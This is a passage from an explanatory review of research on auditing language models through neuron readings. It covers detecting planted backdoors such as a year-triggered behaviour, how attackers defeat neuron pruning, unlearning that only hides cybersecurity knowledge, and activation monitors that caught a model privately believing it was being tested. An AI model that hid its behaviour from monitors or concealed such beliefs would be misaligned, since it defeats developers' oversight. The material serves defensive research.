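The neuron readings account for the last 14 points, or about 24 of the 174 audits in each row. That is a useful gain for an auditor who already has the weights, though smaller than the headline difference between 40% and 75%.

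In one case, researchers had trained the model to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor still identified it all three times using neuron readings. Neurons seem most valuable in cases like this, because an auditor can find a behaviour from the weights without guessing its trigger.

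The 75% figure excludes the clean models, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and ten clean models are too few to measure them well. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using a description of how each model had been trained. Most of the adapters came from public collections of models with planted faults, where each model was usually given a single clear behaviour. A developer's own fine-tuning changes many things at once, most of them harmless, and there is no record of the faults to check an audit against.

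The auditor also needs the right base version, which can be a problem for models shared online. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their ability to refuse. Individuals uploaded most of them. If one of those people also added a backdoor, a comparison with the original model would show both changes, and the auditor would have to tell them apart.

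### From pruning backdoors to finding them

In 2018, before language models like these existed, Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed removing backdoors by deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean data. Suppose someone has trained a network to misread any road sign that carries a yellow sticker. Some neurons may respond only to the sticker, so they hardly fire on ordinary pictures of signs. A defender who doesn't know about the sticker can run the network on ordinary pictures and delete the least active neurons, which may remove the backdoor.

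Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also showed that an attacker could defeat this defense by making the backdoor use neurons that ordinary pictures activate too. They countered this attack by pruning the network and then training it further on clean data. In some cases this cut the attack's success rate to zero while lowering accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%.

If fine-tuning reuses existing neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found, a backdoor in a language model may not have silent neurons of its own. The neurons behind the Israeli food backdoor would presumably also be useful for ordinary questions about food or Israel. Looking only for silent neurons would miss them, and deleting them would damage the model. Comparing the model with its base version doesn't assume that a backdoor is silent, but unlike pruning, it requires a trustworthy base version.

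A defender who finds a backdoor may still be unable to switch it off. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors by steering 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. One direction, built from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting backdoored models, worked no better than random directions. No single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who already knows the trigger has little need for it. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

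### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, so that it has nothing dangerous to reveal even if its refusals fail. They usually check this "unlearning" with a multiple-choice test. If a model that used to do well now scores about 25% on four-option questions, it appears to be guessing.

Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to 新智元, they scored the models on a 1,987-question test both in the usual way, where the model picks a letter, and by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. By the second measure, 14 of the 23 models still preferred the right answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

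"Most" is a stricter condition than it may seem, because a model that passes has probably kept at least a third of what it knew. A model that had forgotten everything would prefer the right answer about 25% of the time. If it still knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, it would be right on k + 0.25(1 − k) of them, which is more than half only when k is above a third. This calculation assumes that the wording of an answer doesn't give it away. Right answers are sometimes longer or more precise than wrong ones, and testing a model that had never learned the material would show how much that affects the result.

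Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupts the computation, much as a trigger sets off a backdoor. In others, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers, and later layers then suppress it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without examining neurons, when they found that models could regain 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

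Hiding knowledge can still be worthwhile, because a closed model that won't produce a dangerous answer is safer than one that will, even if the knowledge remains in its weights. But a developer who releases the weights because the model scores 25% may be wrongly assuming that the knowledge was removed.

Actually removing knowledge from a model is difficult, partly because facts are spread over many neurons. For 15 of the 18 ordinary facts that Shone and Dunlap tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the right answer. In one case, they changed the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of García Márquez. Borges is another famous Latin American writer, so the answer fits the clues the model still had. Removal is also difficult because many neurons serve harmless purposes too.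 The "John" neuron helps with both a password-cracking program and the Gospels, so deleting it to remove knowledge of the program would also affect knowledge of the Gospels.

### The monitors developers use now

Anthropic already uses models' internal activations for monitoring, but mainly with tools that translate them into text rather than by reading individual neurons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A monitor that reads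 only what a model writes could therefore miss more in future.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the translation tools, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a residual-stream activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

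Unlike a single neuron, one description can combine what many neurons contribute, so a defender doesn't have to know in advance which of several hundred thousand neurons to watch. But nothing in the training directly requires a description to be true or even readable, so a fluent description can be wrong. Lindsey says such tools underlie monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

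Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, and neurons could provide another check. If a description includes the claim that a model suspects it is being tested, an auditor can check whether neurons related to tests and evaluations are active, then suppress them and see whether the model behaves differently.
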